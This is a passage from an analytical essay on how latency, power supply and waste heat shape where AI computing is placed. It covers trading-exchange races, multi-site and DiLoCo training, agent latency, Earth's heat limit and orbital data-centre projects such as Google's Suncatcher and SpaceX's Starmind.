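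The races also depend on the exchanges' rule of processing orders one at a time as they arrive. Even if every firm learns the news at the same instant, one of them has to be first. Budish and two other colleagues had earlier proposed frequent batch auctions, in which all orders that arrive within a short interval compete on price. A firm connected to the exchange by 1,000 kilometres of fibre is five milliseconds behind a rival next to the exchange. If the exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, the distant firm would miss an auction that the rival made only when news broke in the last five milliseconds of an interval, which is 5% of the time. Batch auctions would therefore remove most of the reason for firms to locate near the exchange.

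Latency can even spread trading machines out. In *Relativistic statistical arbitrage* (2010), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer studied pairs of assets that trade on distant exchanges and whose prices tend to return to a stable relationship. They showed that the best place to trade such a pair can lie between the two exchanges, and they mapped these places for exchanges around the world. A machine beside one exchange receives the local price at once but the distant price late. At the midpoint, both prices are equally old, and orders reach both exchanges at the same time.

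The midpoint between Chicago and New York is in northeastern Ohio. A machine there could react to news from New York and have orders in both cities within 3.8 milliseconds of the news. A machine in Chicago could place its Chicago order just as soon, but its New York order would arrive 7.7 milliseconds after the news. Firms can also keep servers at both ends, which is better for simple races because a server beside the exchange can act on a signal the moment it arrives. The midpoint helps most when one machine has to weigh up-to-date prices from both cities before trading in either.

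### Where companies build data centres

AI infrastructure is a much larger industry than latency arbitrage. *AI data centers*, an index by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI with satellite images and permits, puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than $400 billion a year, compared with the $5 billion at stake in trading races worldwide.

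Before the AI boom, nearness to customers mattered for only some data centres. In *Where the Cloud Rests*, Fang and Greenstein studied where data centre companies entered the American market in 2018 and 2019. Companies that lease server space to many other firms favoured cities and responded to buyers who wanted their servers nearby. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft put their data centres in a few places, often with low population density, and Fang and Greenstein saw little sign that they would spread further.

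Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that the region had 13% of the world's data centre capacity. The cluster grew up in and around Ashburn, where many internet networks connected to one another in the 1990s. New data centres could connect cheaply to those already there and hire contractors who had built such sites before. Cloud companies also keep synchronized copies of customers' data in several nearby buildings, and every extra kilometre between them delays each update. Latency and the benefits of shared networks and contractors therefore both helped the cluster grow, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

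The largest AI sites are spread out rather than clustered in Northern Virginia or any other single place. Meta's Prometheus is in New Albany, Ohio. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, and the largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee. Crusoe is building a site in Wyoming designed to grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites that together hold about 44% of the world's AI computing. AI computing is therefore concentrated within individual sites, but rival companies show little interest in building close to one another.

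Power explains much of this pattern. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every 10 months, and its computing capacity every 7 months. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months. If the present trend lasted that long, the largest data centre's power capacity would grow about 45-fold. Growth that fast probably can't continue, but the comparison shows why companies choose sites where they can get power soon. The wait also gives them a reason to build several medium-sized sites in different grid regions instead of one enormous one.

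Fibre has much less influence on where sites go, because it is cheap. Epoch AI puts the cost of burying a large bundle at about $60,000 a kilometre, so 1,000 kilometres would cost $60 million. That is about 0.5% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which is around $12 billion before chips. A company can therefore afford to connect a site near a distant source of power, as long as its chips can tolerate the delay.

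### Why the chips that train one model sit close together

Developers train a large model by dividing one calculation among many thousands of chips, in several ways at once. In *data parallelism*, each group of chips has a copy of the model and works on a different batch of text. The groups then combine their results and update every copy in the same way. In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin.

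A slow chip or cable delays the whole training run, because all the copies of the model have to update together. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the company's chief technology officer for cloud computing, says the other chips sit idle until the slowest part finishes. Microsoft built the Fairwater sites on two floors to keep the cables short, even though this made the pipes, cables and weight harder to manage. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* notes that even tens of metres of extra fibre add measurable delay, since the chips exchange data millions of times in each training step. A signal takes 0.15 microseconds to pass through 30 metres of fibre, so if a million exchanges had to happen one after another, those 30 metres would add 0.15 seconds to every step.

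This is the closest thing in industry today to Hanson's dense, hot city. The chips run far faster than people and benefit from being close together, and their owner stacks them vertically and pipes out the heat. But the chips are all training a single model, whereas the residents of Hanson's city are separate minds that choose to talk to each other.

Tight coupling also causes more interruptions as a cluster grows, much as a city becomes more congested. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings in Ohio that work as a single machine. While it trained Meta's Muse Wonder models, faults interrupted the work about once every 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 28 minutes. Meta has since raised the figure to 54,000, but it plans to expand Prometheus to about a million chips, and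 a run using all of them would stop about every three minutes. Meta got more than 85% of the possible useful work out of its chips in the first stage of training, so faults are manageable at the present size. Another tenfold increase would require better hardware or looser coupling.

### Training one model in several places

Data parallelism works far better over long distances than tensor parallelism does, because the groups combine results only once per step. Companies can therefore keep the constant exchanges inside each site and use long cables only for the update. Nvidia tested this by training a model of 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first all in Chicago and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, about 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the time light would need for the round trip in straight fibre. The divided system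 trained at more than 96% of the single-site speed.

Nvidia's software first combined the results within each site and sent only the totals across the long link. It also split the transfer into pieces so the chips could keep computing while data travelled. Both methods reduce the effect of distance, but they don't make signals travel faster.

Distances between linked sites have grown quickly. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) described Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska that were 15 to 50 miles apart. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) reports that WhiteFiber, a smaller company, offered a cluster in 2026 that was split between sites joined by 83 kilometres of fibre, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. Microsoft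 says it needed the distant site for its land and power. It has laid or acquired 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network, but it has not published how much efficiency it loses.

Both ends of that link are large. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site has 636 megawatts of power for computing and the Wisconsin site has 369 megawatts, projected to reach 2,263 by the second quarter of 2028.

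Epoch AI also examined whether a 10-gigawatt training run could span 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network would connect them. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It estimated that returns diminish sharply once each update uses more than 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would need about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, it would have to complete one about every 4.8 seconds.

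Light takes 24 milliseconds to cross the whole network. Sending the updates takes much longer because there is so much data, even on links that carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. In total, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the computers.

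Distance accounts for only about a tenth of the delay in this design. In the 250 milliseconds that Epoch AI allowed for each exchange, a signal could travel 50,000 kilometres through fibre, more than the Earth's circumference. With enough bandwidth, a company could therefore spread one training run over the whole planet. Extending the run to the Moon would slow it down, because the 2.6-second round trip would lengthen each 4.8-second update by more than half.

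Epoch AI still expects companies to choose a single large site whenever they can. Linked sites have more points of failure, need permits from several states and are harder to engineer. A single site can also run any future training method, including one that needs much more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to choose linked sites above about 10 gigawatts, because few places can supply that much power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had projected that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030.

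### Methods that synchronize less often

A method called *DiLoCo* loosens the coupling further. Instead of combining results after every step, each of M groups of chips starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for H steps. Group m ends up with its own version, θₘ. The system then averages the changes:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of all the versions. In DiLoCo's experiments, the model turned out much better when each update also included part of the earlier updates, a technique called momentum. The groups communicate once every H steps instead of after every step, so the total amount of data they send falls by a factor of H.

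The original method still sent the whole model at once and made every group wait for the slowest. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) also removed the waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and returns an updated version. A group that breaks down can rejoin later.

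Douillard and colleagues used a new method to train models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, which performed about as well as models trained in the standard way. To study failures, they simulated 1.2 million chips that each broke down once a year on average. Standard training that could resize itself after a failure spent 58% of its time on useful work, while the new method with eight groups spent 88%. Average scores on text tests were almost identical, at 69.7 and 69.8. A real cluster of that size may behave differently from the simulation.

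Google DeepMind (2026) then used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 billion bits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. This is plausible given the amount of data involved. At two bytes per parameter, the full model is 192 billion bits and would take 38 to 96 seconds to send. One of the 24 fragments used in Douillard and colleagues' experiments would take 1.6 to 4 seconds, and training would continue during the transfer.

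The method also makes training more tolerant of delay. In the experiments, each exchange could take up to two training steps without holding up training. With Epoch AI's 4.8-second steps, that would allow 9.6 seconds, enough for a round trip to the Moon with several seconds left for sending data. For Mars at its nearest, the updates would arrive about 75 steps late, and Streaming DiLoCo's results hold only for small delays. No existing link to the Moon has nearly enough capacity, so the comparison is more useful for understanding delay than for predicting where anyone will train a model.

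These methods have not yet replaced close coupling. The largest model here has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillions Epoch AI considered. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* notes that DiLoCo's periodic exchange still needs a lot of bandwidth and handles slow or failed machines poorly, and the remedy it proposes has been tested only on models of up to about a billion parameters. The chips within each group are still packed as tightly as before.

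Much of the work in training a modern model needs less communication. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and each copy can work alone until it has a result to send. Epoch AI expects much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's computing to go to such attempts and to producing training text. It chose ordinary training for its example because that is the hardest case.

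### Answering users and running agents

Once a model is trained, a company can run thousands of separate copies that don't need to communicate with each other. But the chips that run a single copy must be close together. Erdil calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needs at least 4.3 milliseconds per token. If a company split each of the model's 80 layers between two buildings 10 kilometres apart, and each layer needed two round trips by fibre, the trips would add 16 milliseconds per token. Each token would then take almost five times as long.

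The distance between the copy and its user matters much less. At 100 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes four seconds to write, and a network delay of 100 milliseconds adds 2.5%. A typical reader would take 75 seconds to read the answer, which is about 300 words long. Delay matters more in spoken conversation, because people usually start to reply about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. An extra tenth of a second is noticeable but tolerable. Robots and vehicles need faster reactions for some movements, but they can carry the necessary computer on board.

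Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are even less sensitive to network delay. If an agent works for five hours and calls a distant tool 1,000 times, delays of 100 milliseconds per call add up to 100 seconds, or about 0.6% of that time. Its owner can avoid most of this delay by keeping copies of the tools and files in the same data centre. But an agent that searches a database thousands of times a second should run beside the database.

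### How fast present models think

Writing speeds give a rough estimate of the speed-up, s, of present models. An English token is about three-quarters of a word. People speak at about 150 words per minute, read silently at about 240 and type at perhaps 40. The table compares these speeds with Erdil's ceilings of 56 tokens per second for a model with GPT-4's reported design and 234 for Llama 3, and with the 1,000 or more that some specialized chips reach.

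| Human activity | Human tokens per second | s at 56 tokens per second | s at 234 | s at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5.3 | 11 | 44 | 190 |
| Speaking | 3.3 | 17 | 70 | 300 |
| Typing | 0.9 | 63 | 260 | 1,100 |

A speedup of 100 over human thought is a reasonable round figure near the upper end for ordinary hardware. The distance rule then gives 150 kilometres, or 100 by fibre, for the limit of a tenth of a subjective second that Hanson uses for virtual meetings. A telephone-like conversation, with a limit of two subjective seconds, could span 3,000 kilometres. A reply from the Moon would take more than four subjective minutes.

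But writing speed is an imperfect measure of thinking speed. A person may silently reject several sentences before writing one, while many models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person to reach the same conclusion, writing 100 times as fast means thinking only 10 times as fast. Models also read much faster than they write, because they can process all the words in a text at once. A model that takes in 5,000 tokens per second reads about 900 times as fast as a person.

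Slow tools limit how much a fast agent can speed up a whole job. Suppose 10% of a job is waiting for tests, deliveries or people, and an agent does the rest 100 times as fast as a person. The job then takes 10% + 90%/100, or 10.9%, of the original time, so the agent finishes it about nine times as fast. Even a faster agent could not exceed a tenfold speedup unless the waiting also got shorter.

The 150-kilometre limit is also too strict for most present agents, because they exchange whole messages instead of talking in real time. If two agents take turns writing 300 tokens each at 100 tokens per second, a full exchange takes six seconds. A round trip by fibre to the far side of the Earth adds 0.2 seconds, or about 3%, so the agents could work together almost as well from opposite sides of the planet as from neighbouring racks.

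### Delay and the price of power

The effect of delay on each kind of work depends on how long the work can continue before it needs something from elsewhere. If that time is T, a round trip to a site at distance d adds 5% when 2d/c = 0.05T. The greatest distance at a 5% loss is therefore d = 0.025cT, or 7,500 kilometres for each second of T. The table applies this to the earlier examples, for signals at the full speed of light. Fibre reduces every distance by a third.

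| Work | Time between exchanges, T | Distance at a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Llama 3 writing text | 27 microseconds | 200 m |
| Training with an update every step | 4.8 s | 36,000 km |
| Two agents exchanging messages | 6 s | 45,000 km |
| Agent calling a distant tool | 18 s | 135,000 km |
| Agent reporting once an hour | 1 hour | 27 million km |

Today, latency keeps trading servers near exchanges and the chips that run or train one copy of a model close together. It does little to confine other computing to one planet. At the same 5% loss, work that needs an answer only once every 51 seconds could include the Moon, and work that needs one only every two hours could include Mars at its nearest. These figures leave out bandwidth, repairs and the cost of getting there.

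Everything in the table except the single copy of a model can move to where the power is, but the availability of power matters more than its price. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt system would cost about $240 billion for buildings and computers, or $48 billion a year if they last five years. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $4.4 billion a year. Halving the price of power would save $2.2 billion a year, while running everything 5% slower would waste about $2.6 billion. A company would therefore not accept a 5% slowdown just to halve its power price, but it would accept one to get its chips running several years sooner, which is closer to the choice Microsoft and its rivals now face.

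These distances would shrink as models and chips became faster. At ten times the present speed, agents would exchange messages every 0.6 seconds, and the 5% limit would fall to 4,500 kilometres, or 3,000 by fibre, about the size of a continent. At 100 times, which would make s about 10,000, the limit would be 300 kilometres by fibre. Hanson's pressure to crowd together would then apply to whole groups of AIs, not just to the chips inside each one.

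## Engineering studies: Earth's heat limit and computing in orbit

Companies now put AI data centres where they can get power soon. If energy use kept doubling, getting rid of heat would eventually become harder than getting power. Pipes can carry heat out of a city, as in Hanson's design, but only into the air or the sea. The planet as a whole loses heat only by radiating it to space, and it must get warmer to radiate more.

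### How much heat Earth can shed

The climatologist Mikhail Budyko pointed out in 1969 that waste heat adds to the warmth Earth gets from sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes him and asks whether growing energy use limits how habitable any planet can remain.

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates about the same amount. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature:

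F = σT⁴

where F is in watts per square metre, T is in degrees above absolute zero, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. For F = 240, T is 255 degrees, or −18 °C. That is Earth's temperature as seen from space. The ground is warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat. To shed an extra 3.7 watts per square metre, T has to rise by 1 °C, and feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour would raise the warming at the ground to perhaps 3 °C.

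Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air heats Earth by 3.7 watts per square metre, or about 1,900 terawatts over the planet's 510 million square kilometres. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts, so its energy use would have to grow 95-fold, or double between six and seven times, to have the same effect.

According to the International Energy Agency, data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Their power use would have to double about 15 times for data centres alone to reach 1,900 terawatts.

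| Energy use doubles every | All energy use, from 20 terawatts | Data centres alone, from 55 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 200 years | 450 years |
| 15 years | 99 years | 230 years |
| 5 years | 33 years | 75 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | 15 months |

If the world economy keeps growing at its present pace, it will not reach the heat limit for generations. An em economy that began with today's data centres and doubled every month, as Hanson estimates, would reach it in 15 months, within the year or two he expects the whole em era to last.

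The 1,900-terawatt limit would still allow about 3,500 of Henson's 540-gigawatt ocean spheres, which together would hold almost 100 billion minds running a million times as fast as people. But Henson assumed hardware a thousand times as efficient as the brain. If a kilo-em instead used a thousand times the brain's 20 watts, Hanson's city of a trillion kilo-ems would give off 20,000 terawatts, more than ten times the limit. With Henson's hardware, the same city would give off 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity does now.

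Energy use could physically exceed 1,900 terawatts, which marks a level of harm. Reflecting 1.5% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs would cancel the warming, if governments could agree to do it. The oceans would also delay the warming, since even if none of the heat escaped, 1,900 terawatts would take about two and a half years to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by 1 °C. That is a long delay for an economy that doubles every 15 years, but one that doubles every month would produce ten times as much heat after little more than three months.

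The heat limit applies chiefly to nuclear, fossil and geothermal power, because a solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway. Solar farms are limited by land instead. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, supplying 1,900 terawatts would take about 47 million square kilometres, almost a third of the world's land.

### Whether efficiency removes the limit

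An economy can grow without using more energy if it gets more out of each joule. Suppose output doubles every D years and output per joule doubles every E years. As long as E is longer than D, energy use doubles every

1 / (1/D − 1/E)

years. If output doubles every year and efficiency every two years, energy use doubles every two years, and the 6.6 doublings take 13 years. If efficiency keeps up with output, energy use never grows at all.

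*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a Google paper by Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), reports that the energy for one query to Gemini models fell 33-fold in a year, or about five doublings of efficiency. Data centres still needed more energy than before, because the use of AI grew even faster.

Such gains cannot continue past the minimum energy for erasing a bit. If today's computers use a million times that minimum, their efficiency can double only 20 more times, which would take four years at 33-fold gains per year. With the 6.6 doublings of energy use, output could double almost 27 times before reaching the limit. That would take 400 years if output doubled every 15 years, but a little over two years if it doubled every month.

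Reversible computing avoids the minimum, but it needs far more hardware. A reversible processor at half speed uses a quarter of the power, so doubling output without using more power takes four times as many processors, each running half as fast. Ten doublings would take about a million times the hardware. At the same density, the city would become 100 times wider, and signals would take 100 times as long to cross it. A planet at its heat limit could keep adding reversible computers, but its minds would find it increasingly hard to work closely together.

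Some heat would remain, because even reversible computers sometimes have to erase bits, and smelting metal takes a minimum amount of energy that better chips can't lower. Efficiency can delay the heat limit by centuries in a slow-growing economy, but only by a year or two in one that grows as fast as Hanson expects.

### Google's satellites in formation

Computers in orbit release their heat into space instead of on Earth, and the laser or radio signals that send their answers back carry almost no heat. For Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for computing in orbit, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose satellites that carry the company's AI chips, called TPUs, in a *dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit*. This orbit follows the line between day and night, so the satellites' solar panels are almost always in sunlight. In some orbits, a panel collects up to eight times as much energy in a year as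 one on the ground at middle latitudes.

The example cluster has 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometres, all within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. No one has yet flown so many satellites so close together. The satellites mostly coast, each on a slightly different orbit, and the cluster changes shape twice per orbit but stays together. Earth's bulge at the equator would slowly pull the cluster out of shape, but a small change to the starting pattern reduces this drift to less than three metres per second per year for each kilometre from the centre.

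Google wants the satellites close together mainly for bandwidth. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 billion bits per second, while a cluster that trains models would need about 10 trillion on each link. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away collects a quarter of the light. At short range, enough light arrives for the links to use the same equipment as data centres on the ground. At even shorter range, several beams fit side by side in the same 10-centimetre opening, four at 1.25 kilometres and sixteen at 320 metres. A laboratory bench test reached 800 billion bits per second in each direction.

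Bandwidth is another reason to cluster computers in orbit, and it has little to do with thinking speed. A company can increase bandwidth between two sites on the ground by laying more fibre, but in orbit it has to add or enlarge telescopes or bring the satellites closer together.

Google has flown one prototype. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) describes a refrigerator-sized satellite with four TPUs that will answer simple queries with a small version of Google's Gemma model. It can run for only 15 minutes at a time before it has to cool down. The satellite launched on 1 October 2026 with about a kilowatt of solar power and should work for a year (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the link between them.

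A larger test is due to launch in early 2029 on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026) reports that each satellite should have about as much computing capacity as one data centre rack. Google has not said whether or when it will build a working data centre in orbit.

### SpaceX, Starcloud and other programmes

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, for permission to operate a much larger system of up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, with some satellites in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. Lasers would link the satellites to one another and to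 SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which would pass the data to the ground.

The Trump administration approved SpaceX's orbital data-center system on 25 November (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The satellites, called Starmind, will be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). SpaceX had asked to be exempt from the usual deadlines for launching satellites, but the approval included deadlines and limits on radio spectrum (CircleID, *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*).

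Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reported that on 1 December Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. The platform will go into the Starmind satellites and perhaps into other companies' spacecraft, according to Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*.

If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, a million of them would supply 100 gigawatts, almost twice what the world's data centres now use on average. They would be about 70 kilometres apart if spread evenly through the approved altitudes. Real orbits would space them less evenly, but they would still form a thin shell around the planet, very different from Google's tight formation.

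Starcloud, an American startup, put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. It has described an eventual 5-gigawatt station with solar panels and radiators about four kilometres on each side. In August 2026 it raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer many small satellites to giant spacecraft, because people or robots would have to assemble a giant spacecraft in space, and it would need a heavier frame and have more trouble avoiding collisions.

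China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025 and plans to have 2,800. The satellites, connected by laser links of up to 100 billion bits per second, are mainly meant to process data collected in space before sending it to Earth. ASCEND, a study led by the aerospace company Thales Alenia Space for the European Commission, concluded in 2024 that a gigawatt of orbital data centres by 2050 was feasible, but that they would reduce emissions only if Europe built a launcher that emitted about a tenth as much as present ones.

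### What launch would cost

Google's case for the economics rests on the price of launch. For a satellite of mass m that supplies power P for L years, at a launch price of c per kilogram, the cost of launching each kilowatt for a year is

c × m / (P × L)

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues apply this to SpaceX's Starlink v2 mini satellite, which weighs 575 kilograms and, by their estimate, generates 28 kilowatts for five years. The last column scales their figures up to one gigawatt, which would take about 36,000 of these satellites, weighing 20,500 tonnes in total.

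| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt per year | Launch cost for 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 (Falcon 9 today) | $14,700 | $74 billion |
| $300 | $1,200 | $6.2 billion |
| $200 | $810 | $4.1 billion |

American data centres spend between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year on electricity, so at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about as much as power on the ground. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. If that trend continued, the price would reach $200 around 2035, after SpaceX had launched another 370,000 tonnes. That is about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or 180 a year. With 70% fewer launches, the price would fall to about $300.

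The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, and Starlink satellites don't carry racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them. It also concerns electricity, which is only about 8% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. Free sunlight could therefore save no more than 8%, unless a satellite also cost less than the building it replaced. A gigawatt data centre costs about $12 billion before chips, and at $200 per kilogram, launch alone would cost a third of that. At today's prices, launch would cost six times as much.

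Avoiding delays on the ground is a better argument for building in orbit. Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) reports that a new data centre can wait five to 15 years for power in some places, because of grid queues, permits and local opposition. A satellite needs no grid connection. But Space Daily also points out that getting a few servers into orbit sooner does not match a large data centre. At Starlink's ratio of mass to power, a gigawatt would take about 100 Starship flights. SpaceX's million satellites, at 100 kilowatts each, would take about 10,000 flights, and replacing them every five years would take 2,000 flights a year. That is 11 times the rate in Google's forecast, though a lighter design would need fewer flights.

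Launch price is the most uncertain number in the case for computing in orbit, because it depends on how many times SpaceX can reuse Starship, which is still new. If SpaceX reused every part of the rocket ten times, its own cost would be $60 per kilogram or less, according to Google's analysis. But SpaceX has few competitors, so it might charge customers far more.

### Radiators, radiation and repair

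A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all its waste heat, just as a planet does. By the fourth-power law, each side of a perfect radiator at 60 °C gives off about 700 watts per square metre. A realistic panel that radiates from both sides and absorbs a little heat from Earth sheds about 1,150 watts per square metre of panel. The solar panels on a Starlink satellite supply about 270 watts per square metre. The radiators can therefore have less than a quarter of the area of the solar panels, and running them at 100 °C would shrink them by more than a third.

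The area of the radiators therefore does not rule out orbital data centres, contrary to what some critics think, but their weight is a real difficulty. According to Rojas, Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, told reporters that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the prototype. Because of the prototype's 15-minute limit, Google has also not yet shown that it can cool its chips continuously in orbit. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining solar power, computing and cooling in one panel. Its computing units are half a metre apart, and copper wires between them carry 800 billion bits per second, so the design needs no lasers for its internal links.

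Radiation damages chips slowly and also causes sudden errors. Google tested its Trillium TPU in a proton beam at a laboratory in California. A shielded chip in the planned orbit would absorb about 750 rads of radiation in five years. The memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, and nothing failed permanently even at 15,000. Slow damage therefore looks manageable for a five-year mission.

The sudden errors are a greater problem for training. In the tests, chips made about one silent error per 17 rads, giving a wrong result without reporting a fault. At 150 rads a year, each chip would make about nine a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this is probably acceptable for answering queries, where it would spoil about one answer in three million, but they want more study before training models in orbit. A training run on 100,000 chips would have a silent error about every 36 seconds. Memory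 errors that the hardware detects but can't correct, which halted the tests, would occur about every minute and a half. On the ground, faults interrupt a run of that size about every 28 minutes, judging from Meta's experience.

Better error checking would help, and so would methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, which keep training going when one group of chips fails.

Repairs are harder in orbit. As *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes, data centres on the ground rely on human maintenance, and technicians can swap a failed chip cheaply. Google's simplest solution for orbit is to send spares. If 5% of the remaining chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the owner loses about 12% of the computing it paid for over five years. In Epoch AI's example, that loss is worth more than the whole electricity bill. The loss would be smaller if chips became obsolete in less than five years, since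 an owner on the ground would be replacing them too.

### How closely minds in orbit could work together

For people on the ground, the distance to low orbit hardly matters. A round trip to a satellite 650 kilometres overhead takes 4.3 milliseconds. The satellite circles the Earth in about 98 minutes, so it is rarely overhead, but even when it is on the far side of the planet, a round trip relayed through other satellites takes only about 150 milliseconds. Under the 5% rule from the last section, work that runs for a tenth of a second between exchanges with the ground could move to a satellite overhead, and work that runs for three seconds could move to any satellite in low orbit.

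The link to the ground can also carry a great deal of text. In 2023, a NASA experiment sent 200 billion bits per second by laser from low orbit to the ground. At about four bytes per token, that is enough for six billion tokens a second, or 60 million readers receiving 100 tokens a second. Video would fill the link with far fewer users. Clouds can block a laser, so a real service would need many ground stations.

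A kilo-em in orbit would wait more than four subjective seconds for a reply from a ground station directly below, and two and a half subjective minutes for one from the far side of the planet. With 60 exchanges for every subjective hour of work, the waits would add up to about four minutes in the first case and almost two and a half hours in the second. Minds that talk constantly would therefore have to live in the same cluster, whether in orbit or on the ground.

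Google's cluster is small enough for virtual meetings between kilo-ems. A signal crosses its two kilometres and returns in 13 microseconds, which would feel like about a hundredth of a second to a kilo-em. In SpaceX's system, a round trip between neighbours 70 kilometres apart would feel like almost half a second, too long for a virtual meeting but short enough for a conversation like a phone call. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes using both arrangements, with scattered satellites near users for quick requests and tight formations in dawn-dusk orbits for heavy computing.

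The satellites in Google's formation all fly in nearly the same plane, so at a fixed spacing their number grows with the square of the cluster's radius. If each had the power of a 100-kilowatt rack, the 81 satellites would supply about 8 megawatts. A gigawatt would take 10,000 satellites in a cluster 22 kilometres across, which is wider than the 15 kilometres Hanson allows for kilo-ems at opposite edges to meet. A cluster 15 kilometres across would supply about 460 megawatts.

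Packing the satellites more tightly helps only up to a point, because solar panels need area. Panels completely filling a circle 15 kilometres across would supply about 47 gigawatts, while Henson's seawater-cooled sphere, 300 metres across, uses 540 gigawatts. Computers on the ground can fill a volume because cables can bring in power from far away and water can carry off the heat, whereas a solar-powered cluster in orbit has to spread out over a surface. A cluster powered by a nuclear reactor would not need solar panels, but it would still need radiators.

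Orbit therefore suits work that can be split into many separate pieces, such as running thousands of copies of a model for thousands of users. The dense city of fast minds that Hanson describes would be easier to build beside an ocean than in orbit.

### Low orbit and the heat limit

Moving computing to low orbit relieves Earth's heat less than it seems to, because satellites radiate some of their heat onto Earth. A panel that turns 22% of sunlight into electricity absorbs about four kilowatts of sunlight for each kilowatt it delivers, all of which becomes heat on the satellite. In a dawn-dusk orbit at 650 kilometres, Earth fills about a quarter of the view from each side of a Sun-facing panel, so about a quarter of the heat radiates onto Earth. That adds roughly one kilowatt for every kilowatt of computing, from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

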